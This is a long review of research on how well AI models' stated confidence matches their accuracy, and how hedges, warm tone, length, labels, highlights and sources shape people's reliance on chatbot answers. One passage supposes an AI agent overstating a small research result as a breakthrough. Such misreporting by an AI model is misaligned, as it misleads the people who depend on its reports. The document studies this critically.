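Damani and colleagues trained a small open model (7 billion parameters) on HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked information needed to answer them. They compared their method with several ways of getting confidence estimates from a model trained with the ordinary reward. The columns for new tasks show averages over six other question sets.

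| Source of the confidence figure | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, second model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
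| Reward with Brier penalty, stated percentage | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model's stated percentages carried practically no information about whether its answers were right. The first row is what one would see if it stated 100% every time. It got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right, so constant certainty would give an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its results on the new tasks, where it was right 54% of the time, fit the same calculation.

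Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, and did so best of all on HotpotQA, but they were far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so the words of the answer are almost certain by the time it writes them. The probe's figures were about right on average, though not on new tasks, and they hardly distinguished one answer from another.

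The Brier penalty brought the largest improvement, with little loss of accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%). The ordinary model could have achieved nearly the same fall in ECE by stating 63% every time, so that fall is less impressive than it looks. A reader deciding which answers to check would instead notice the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues found no such rise with their Brier reward, perhaps because their model almost always stated high confidence at the start.

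On new tasks, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. In mathematics, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first imitated 500 written analyses of uncertainty was the best calibrated in mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the imitation stage overwrote some of what the model had learned. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

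Temperature scaling is an alternative to retraining. It corrects the confidence figures afterwards by dividing the log-odds of each figure by a constant, which the developer fits on questions with known answers. A constant of 2.5 turns 98% into about 83% and 90% into about 71%. The order of the answers stays the same, so this can repair calibration but not discrimination. It might help a great deal with the token probabilities in the table, where the order was good but the level was wrong, but it wouldn't help a model that always gives 100% as its confidence.

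### Results for recent models

ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, consists of 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some need spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others ask for a particular word in a book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best two of the 15 models tested had a Brier score of 0.103. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the company's newest models. Its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

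One volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question, and got a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer was right less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.5% of the time against 82.7%) but improved the score more by varying the stated confidence. Had Gemini stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so its actual figures improved the score by 0.04. Had the volunteer stated 70.5% for every answer, the score would have been 0.208, so the volunteer's actual figures improved it by 0.10. One person is too few to generalise from, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the best models' Brier scores came from answering more questions correctly.

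In this test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Most refusals on the book questions came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so some models' calibration scores partly reflect copyright policy. More reasoning seemed to help, up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but was 0.121 with high effort. On questions that only someone who was there could answer, the better models tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that.

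Calibration also varies with the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and report their confidence level. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 each had an average calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 0.13. The paper describes only these three results as respectable. Gemini 3 had the second-best accuracy but an error of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly well calibrated even though it was right only 41% of the time.

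The averages don't show how the models differed at the top level of confidence, which matters to anyone who checks only doubtful answers. At that level, GPT-5.2's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point, Claude's by 5 and Gemini 3.1's by 12. A user could reasonably have accepted GPT-5.2's most confident proofs without checking them, but doing so would have been unsafe with most of the models tested.

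GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, looks worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six developers as agents that answer questions from evidence. It stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. In the harder condition, where the relevant evidence was buried, the model gave 123 answers with a confidence figure:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Incorrect |
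|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 118 | 96 | 22 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 60–79% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model's doubts were usually justified but rare. It marked only five answers below 90%, and four of them were wrong. A reader who checked only those five would have found four of the 26 errors. Temperature scaling could bring the 98% closer to the model's actual accuracy, but it would not separate the 22 confident errors from the 96 correct answers.

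Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels in the same test. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The proof test and this one used different tasks and models, so they cannot show that OpenAI's models have become less calibrated over time. They do show that a good result on one task is little reason to trust a newer model's percentages on another.

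Forecasting is a stricter test of stated probabilities, because no model can have memorised answers that nobody knows yet. The prediction platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and people forecast the same events. A good score would be weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because developers build the competing bots specially for forecasting. The score would also partly reflect how much the system knew about the subject, as the Brier score does.

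### Whether the wording matches the estimate

Most of these tests ask models to state their confidence as a number, but under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should express it in words unless somebody asks for a number. To test the words, researchers need to compare how decisive an answer sounds, which a person or another model can rate, with the model's own confidence, which they can estimate by sampling repeated answers. If a chatbot writes "The cause is a lack of B12" and a rater takes this to convey 95% confidence, but only six of ten repeated answers name B12, the gap is 35 points. Writing "It's probably B12" instead might close most of that gap.

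Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a measure of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, and found that the models they tested, which are now old, did poorly. The models often stated an answer without hedging even when they gave a different one on the next attempt. Terranova and colleagues' more recent comparison is less direct, because it judged each signal against accuracy. But hedges were a worse guide to accuracy than token probabilities, so the hedges evidently left out some of the information in the probabilities.

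Faithful wording does not protect against consistent errors. If a model wrongly gives B12 as the cause all ten times, it can state that answer without hedging and get a perfect score for faithfulness. It would satisfy Anthropic's request not to convey more confidence than it has, but it would still mislead the patient.

It is also unclear which estimate of uncertainty a model's words should match, since a hedge could agree with one estimate and conflict with another. Villavicencio and colleagues produced three kinds of uncertainty for the same responses: one percentage for the whole answer, one for each step of the argument, and token probabilities for each word. Before showing these to anyone, they checked the responses by hand for contradictions, such as low uncertainty about the whole answer beside high uncertainty about every step. Training may reduce the problem, as Damani and colleagues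 found that their reward made a model less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers on different attempts.

A model has more opportunities to convey unwarranted confidence in longer work. For example, an agent might spend days looking for a better way to train models, find a small improvement, and report it as a breakthrough.

An agent that gives well-calibrated percentages on short questions could still exaggerate its results in a research report. A report contains many claims, with no single answer to attach a percentage to, and it can exaggerate through emphasis or omission as well as through missing hedges. To detect this, the reader would have to check the results independently, which may take much of the work that the agent was supposed to save.

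## Experiments on wording: hedges, tone and length in chatbot answers

### What readers infer from an explanation

Wording that matches a model's confidence helps only if readers understand it as intended. Steyvers and colleagues measured the calibration gap with 301 people in the US, who each judged 40 answers using only a model's explanations. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions.

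In one experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In another, 179 people read explanations that the researchers prompted the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The figures for matched wording use only the estimates from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

| Model | ECE: model's own confidence | ECE: readers, default wording | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model's own confidence | AUROC: readers, default wording | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
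|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (exam questions) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 (exam questions) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini (trivia) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default wording, readers trusted the exam answers too much. Their estimates were off by an average of 26 to 29 percentage points, compared with 10 to 15 for the models' own confidence. The calibration gap was small on trivia, but this was partly because the model's own confidence was too low. Readers were just as bad at telling correct trivia answers from incorrect ones as they were with exam answers.

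The choice of questions may explain some of the excess trust. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how the estimates rank the answers.

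Length misled readers too. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only a hedge and the answer, in about nine words. Confidence rose with each step up in length, but discrimination did not improve. Across the three models, readers' AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version. (Both figures are low because they include hedges that didn't fit the model's confidence.)

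Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between about a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUROC between readers and models. But no participant used a system that hedged consistently. The researchers selected the matching cases afterwards, using the cut-offs that gave the best results. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to 65% confidence and "sure" as a match above 75%. Readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.69 with these cut-offs and 0.65 averaged over all the cut-offs tried, compared with 0.59 without matching.

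The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as the opening phrase. Models told to sound unsure gave reasons for doubt, and one explanation ended by recommending a different answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

Better estimates did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but they had only their own knowledge to find a better one.

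### Whether hedges reduce reliance only on wrong answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong.

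One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either a first-person one such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems" for the other. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

People who saw unhedged answers agreed with the assistant 80.9% of the time, and 63.9% of their own answers were correct. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, with agreement at 77.6% and accuracy at 67.9%. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, but this comparison is weak evidence about how people would do with better systems, because the assistant was no more accurate than chance. People without AI also used an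 internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged answers.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the assistant got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants' own final answers were correct:

| What participants saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
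| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges reduced reliance on correct answers as well as incorrect ones. A first-person hedge made people about 8 percentage points more likely to avoid the assistant's error and 3 points less likely to accept a correct answer. For an impersonal hedge, the figures were 15 and 12 points. Even with a hedge, about half of the wrong answers still misled people.

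The first-person group did better overall, although the impersonal hedge had a larger effect on the answers that contained it. "I'm not sure" may have made people wary of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. When those answers were wrong, people in the first-person group still gave the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the other two AI groups.

Participants' written comments afterwards support this. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Although first-person hedges prevented more errors, they also made people less willing to use the assistant (2.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 without hedges), so a developer that adopts them could lose users. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use the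 assistant.

### What "likely" means to people and to models

Kim's hedges all expressed roughly the same degree of doubt. A chatbot could be more precise by choosing between "possible", "likely" and "almost certain", provided that readers roughly agree on the probability each word conveys. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined older psychological studies into a table of 115 such phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. In the table, "tossup" corresponds to 50% and "definite" to 99%.

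They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 include such phrases in their answers and used the human figures as confidence scores. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where wrong answers tended to contain the more confident phrases.

As a remedy, Duan and colleagues used each model's past answers to find the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the model was correct. This gives developers a better estimate, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the phrase. Suppose a model's "likely" answers are right 90% of the time, but a reader takes "likely" to mean 70%. If the reader checks every answer they think has less than an 80% chance of being right, they will check all of these answers, most of them needlessly.

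Newer models seem to interpret expressions of probability roughly as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 such expressions into numbers, and compared the results with a human benchmark drawn from 20 studies. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. Their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but somewhat higher for most of the others.

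Models and people differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because people's readings cluster near zero and near 50%. A chatbot would do better to avoid the word, since it can't convey the same probability to both groups. The test covers only how models interpret words in isolation. A model could give the usual number for "likely" when asked and still use the word in answers that are nearly always right.

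Fixed lists of words leave out many of the hedges chatbots write, such as "I am not entirely sure". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) therefore collected human judgements of a wider range of hedged language. Researchers can use these judgements to estimate how confident an answer sounds without matching it to one listed phrase.

### The same phrase in different settings and languages

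Even when a phrase has an agreed average meaning, its effect can depend on who uses it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, tested this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and only the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". They could either rely on the hidden answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up, which scored nothing. The researchers used phrases that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 often produced. Each of their three experiments had 50 participants.

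In one experiment, each player used two systems. One mixed moderately confident phrases with very confident ones, and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with very doubtful ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful system. How players interpreted a moderate phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" thus depended on what else the system said. If a developer made a chatbot hedge more often, users might heed its existing moderate hedges less.

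Players also relied on very doubtful replies more often in mathematics than in law, about 15% of the time compared with 7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may think of AI systems as good at calculating. A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than three points.

Players could not judge whether a reply was plausible because they never saw the answers, so the game probably exaggerates the influence of the phrases. In ordinary use, many answers contain no such phrase. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models of that period were reluctant to express uncertainty, and overused expressions of certainty when asked to state their confidence. People tend to rely on plain statements even more than on "I'm certain", so leaving out a hedge also affects how much they rely on an answer.

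In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar game with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 per language pair. They also examined how GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models expressed confidence when prompted to. GPT-4o's wording followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think", whereas in English 96% were moderate or strong.

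Japanese readers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Readers apparently discount hedges where hedging is customary. The Japanese readers also relied more on strongly worded answers, 79% of the time in Japanese compared with an average of 66% in English across all participants.

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong 15% of the time in Japanese and 11% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these error rates by the reliance rates to estimate how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and believed, and got about 12% for Japanese and 7% for English. The estimate assumes that people are equally likely to accept right and wrong answers, which was true in the game because the answers were hidden. It also leaves out how often the model words its answers strongly. Still, reliance differed between the two languages, so a hedge tested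 in English may not have the same effect when translated.

### Friendly chatbots and false advice

A chatbot's tone can change what people believe without expressing any degree of confidence. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one ready-made question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and asked participants to rate its credibility.

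People found the more conversational assistant more credible. According to Liao and Sundar, this is because its conversational replies weakened the "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

The experiment also compared four groups. One saw only a warning icon, one had to press a button that checked the claim against evidence, one could press it if they wished, and one had no such option. McVerry (2026) writes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a university news report, that nearly half of those who had the choice used the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, so the icon alone was not enough to lower it. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, which makes the effect of the optional button hard to isolate.

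Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a less conversational assistant would also have made people doubt good advice.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that was wrong half the time. For one group, the chatbot rewrote its neutral answers in a warm style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and an offer to explore the subject further. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one.

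Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others nothing. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while ordinary web searches made no clear difference. But participants chose their own sources, so more capable people may have been the ones who preferred AI.

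Yazan and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of warmth, because their neutral chatbot already seemed fairly warm, scoring 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 5.7 for the warm version. However, they chose questions that are hard for chatbots, so errors were far more common than in everyday use.

### Which results depend on the model

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and much better ones have replaced them. Some of the results describe the models themselves, such as how often default answers were wrong, how often they included a hedge and which answers had one, and these could all change with the next release. The calibration gap that Steyvers and colleagues measured therefore applies to three old models and their readers, and researchers would have to measure it again for a current chatbot.

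The effects of length, warmth and first-person wording depend more on the reader, because the researchers varied these features themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a later experiment that similarly found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. A better model won't remove readers' tendencies by itself, but it could make them less harmful. For example, if a model wrote more only when it knew more, people would be right to trust its longer answers.

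The value of a hedge depends on both the model and the reader. Kim and colleagues used an assistant that was wrong half of the time, which left hedges many errors to prevent. Suppose people responded to impersonal hedges as they did in that experiment, but the assistant was right with probability $a$ and hedged every answer. Their accuracy would change, in percentage points, by

$$15.2(1-a)-11.7a,$$

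which is positive only when $a$ is below about 57%. For first-person hedges the limit is about 74%. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, hedging everything impersonally would lower its users' accuracy by about nine points.

Hedging only the doubtful answers works better than hedging all of them. An impersonal hedge on all 100 of System B's answers would leave readers with about four fewer correct answers, while the same hedge on only the 40 marked 40%, which include 24 of its 30 errors, would give them about two more. These estimates assume that readers would respond as people did to randomly placed hedges. If readers noticed that hedged answers were often wrong, they might check more of them, which would increase the benefit.

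## Experiments on displays: percentages, labels, highlights and sources

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

A display can show confidence without changing the wording of an answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran an early test of such a display, before today's chatbots, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They asked 72 people to guess whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a guess, and could then switch to an AI's prediction. Half of the groups also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

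People who saw these figures switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. The others switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The figures therefore made people trust the AI more when it deserved more trust, but didn't make people's final answers more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think this was because the same cases were hard for people and the AI. People were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. People mostly agreed with the AI already when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better when its confidence was low.

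The same could happen to a reader of System B. Accepting every answer gives 70 correct, including 16 of the 40 marked 40%. Suppose the reader instead uses their own judgement on those 40 questions. The total falls to 68 if they get 35% of them right, and rises to 78 if they know things the system doesn't and get 60% right, even though the display is equally accurate in both cases.

The usefulness of conformal prediction sets depends even more on the reader's knowledge, because the reader has to choose from a list. Suppose an AI produces sets for 100 patients with 90% coverage. For 50 patients, the set contains one diagnosis, which is correct in 48 cases. For the other 50, the set contains three diagnoses. It includes the correct one in 42 cases, and the AI's first choice is correct in 22. Following the AI's first choice would give 70 correct diagnoses across all 100 patients. Someone who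 picked at random from each set of three would get about 62, while a doctor who found the right diagnosis in 35 of the 42 cases would get 83. The sets omit the correct diagnosis for ten patients, so even the doctor would have to look beyond the set in those cases.

A test of whether prediction sets help people should compare them with lists of a fixed length. Any short list might help someone who can choose well, so comparing them with giving people no list would not show whether varying the length to reflect uncertainty had helped.

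### Labels and percentages

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

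The researchers compared six conditions:

- no indicator
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons together with a confident or doubtful sentence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

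People who saw a confidence indicator rated answers' accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62, which is still above the middle of the scale. The researchers had assigned confidence independently of correctness, yet the indicator influenced people about as much as correctness did.

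Learning whether the answer was right had a far larger effect. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. The published averages imply a fall of about 1.5 points after an error shown with high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may judge confident errors especially harshly. But the extra loss was small, and part of it may have cancelled the trust that the high-confidence indicator had added.

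The type of indicator made little difference. Before learning the truth, people who saw labels or source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw percentages, although most of the earlier interviewees had preferred percentages. Afterwards, trust no longer depended on the indicator. People trusted the medical answers less than the others both before and after.

These small effects don't show that an accurate confidence display would fail. In this experiment, high confidence was as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one, so a stronger influence on people's beliefs would have done as much harm as good. Participants also had no decision to make. Because each saw only one answer, they couldn't learn whether the chatbot was right more often when it was confident.

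### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

A single number can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays on 192 US adults. Nearly all had degrees, and none had medical jobs. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prewritten answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in the answers or search the web.

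One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
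| One figure for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A figure for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word shading made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them work out when to agree. Agreement with correct answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with incorrect ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. Because half of the answers were wrong, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy barely changed. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same changes would have raised accuracy by nearly five points, but so would anything else that increased agreement by as much.

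The other two displays left agreement about the same but made people less confident in their own answers. The figures for each step also reduced checking. People who saw them clicked on links for about 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside evidence. One participant said they didn't check because the AI had summarized "all key information".

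Less checking did not noticeably reduce accuracy here, perhaps because checking helped little on such difficult questions. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right. A display that discouraged searching could do more harm on questions that a quick search would answer.

No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, though with 48 people per group the study could have missed a modest effect. The study also cannot show that the level of detail caused the changes in behaviour, because the displays differed in other ways. The word shading came from token probabilities, while the other figures came from the model's own statements, and a bar, a diagram and red shading may each affect people differently. The researchers chose methods that suited each level, which made the displays more realistic but harder to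 compare.

### What to highlight

Token probabilities partly reflect uncertainty about wording, so shading based on them can mark the wrong words. In computer code, for example, a function can have almost any name. A model may assign a low probability to the name it generates, even though the name is fine, and a high probability to a wrong number.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three pieces of code that OpenAI's Codex model had written in 2022. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and the third had highlights on the tokens that a programmer would be most likely to change.

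| Highlights | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Automated tests passed | Highlighted tokens that people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 26% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 65% |

Programmers worked significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, because it cut off 70% of attempts with no highlights or with probability-based ones, but only 44% of those with edit-based ones.

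This is close to a best case for edit-based highlights, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers correct the same code beforehand to find out which tokens people would change. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had yet corrected, perhaps from records of how users changed earlier suggestions.

Even good highlights can make people overlook errors elsewhere. In one exercise, changing only the highlighted tokens produced code that passed the provided tests but failed in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. The numbers are too small to show that highlights caused the mistake, but the programmers with edit-based highlights made it sooner.

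Highlights that mark supporting evidence may have the opposite problem and make a wrong answer look well founded. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model tags the facts it takes from the question, and warns that these tags may lead users to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, a second model rated each tag. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of tags in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct ones. But it gave high ratings to 73.0% of the tags in wrong answers, so most of them would still have looked convincing.

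Highlights can also raise trust when they reveal doubt. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted a model more with any of six displays of how factual its response was than with none. After seeing the scores, people who had first thought the response accurate lowered their trust, while those who had doubted it raised theirs. People who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time anyway, so it is unclear whether the scores corrected both groups.

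### Hiding doubtful content

Some of the programmers asked why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested that idea on 148 employees of their own company, IBM. Each participant read four of ChatGPT's short biographies of obscure people, in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. For each one, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check the relevant Wikipedia page.

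Each of the five groups saw a different version. A sentence saying that someone moved to Paris in 1950 could appear unchanged, with the doubtful part highlighted in orange, with the reliable parts highlighted in blue, with the doubtful part replaced by dots, or reworded as a vaguer claim, such as that the person moved to another country in the 1950s.

| Version | Correct judgements | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
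|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Removing doubtful content or making it vaguer raised trust compared with each of the other versions. Participants did not rate these biographies as significantly less complete or coherent, perhaps because they knew nothing about the people and couldn't tell what was missing. Both versions also led to more correct judgements than highlighting the doubtful parts, but the improvement over the unchanged text was not statistically significant. The differences in how often people opened Wikipedia were not significant either.

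Do and Geyer assumed that the system could identify exactly which facts were wrong. They used labels from people who had already checked each fact, and they edited the vaguer versions by hand. The extra trust was therefore deserved, because the text people read was more accurate.

A real system would miss some wrong facts and flag some correct ones. Suppose a biography contains 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, and the system flags 80% of the wrong facts and 20% of the correct ones. Hiding everything it flags would remove 12 errors and about four correct facts. Of the 18 facts left, three would be wrong and unmarked. Highlighting would leave the same three errors unmarked, but readers could still see the four correct facts and check them. Hiding is therefore more attractive when the system detects errors well and readers are unlikely to check. Do and Geyer add that their findings do not apply to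 high-stakes decisions in which people must check the AI's work.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources let readers find errors that the system has missed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sources on 308 US adults, who answered hard factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The last column of the table gives the average of the two columns before it.

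| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Few of the other displays tested had both effects. Sources can do this because they contain information about the question that readers can compare with the answer.

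Adding an explanation to the sources made people 6.5 percentage points more likely to accept right answers and 8.7 points more likely to accept wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, the explanation would improve their overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, but they would notice fewer of its errors.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, and 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still got the answer right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of this difference may be due to the kind of people who chose to click.

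The sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that all were real, relevant and mostly accurate. An earlier evaluation they cite found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made claims that the sources did not support. Several participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, so bad sources could increase trust among readers who never open them. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, similarly found that the answers people trusted were not always the better ones.

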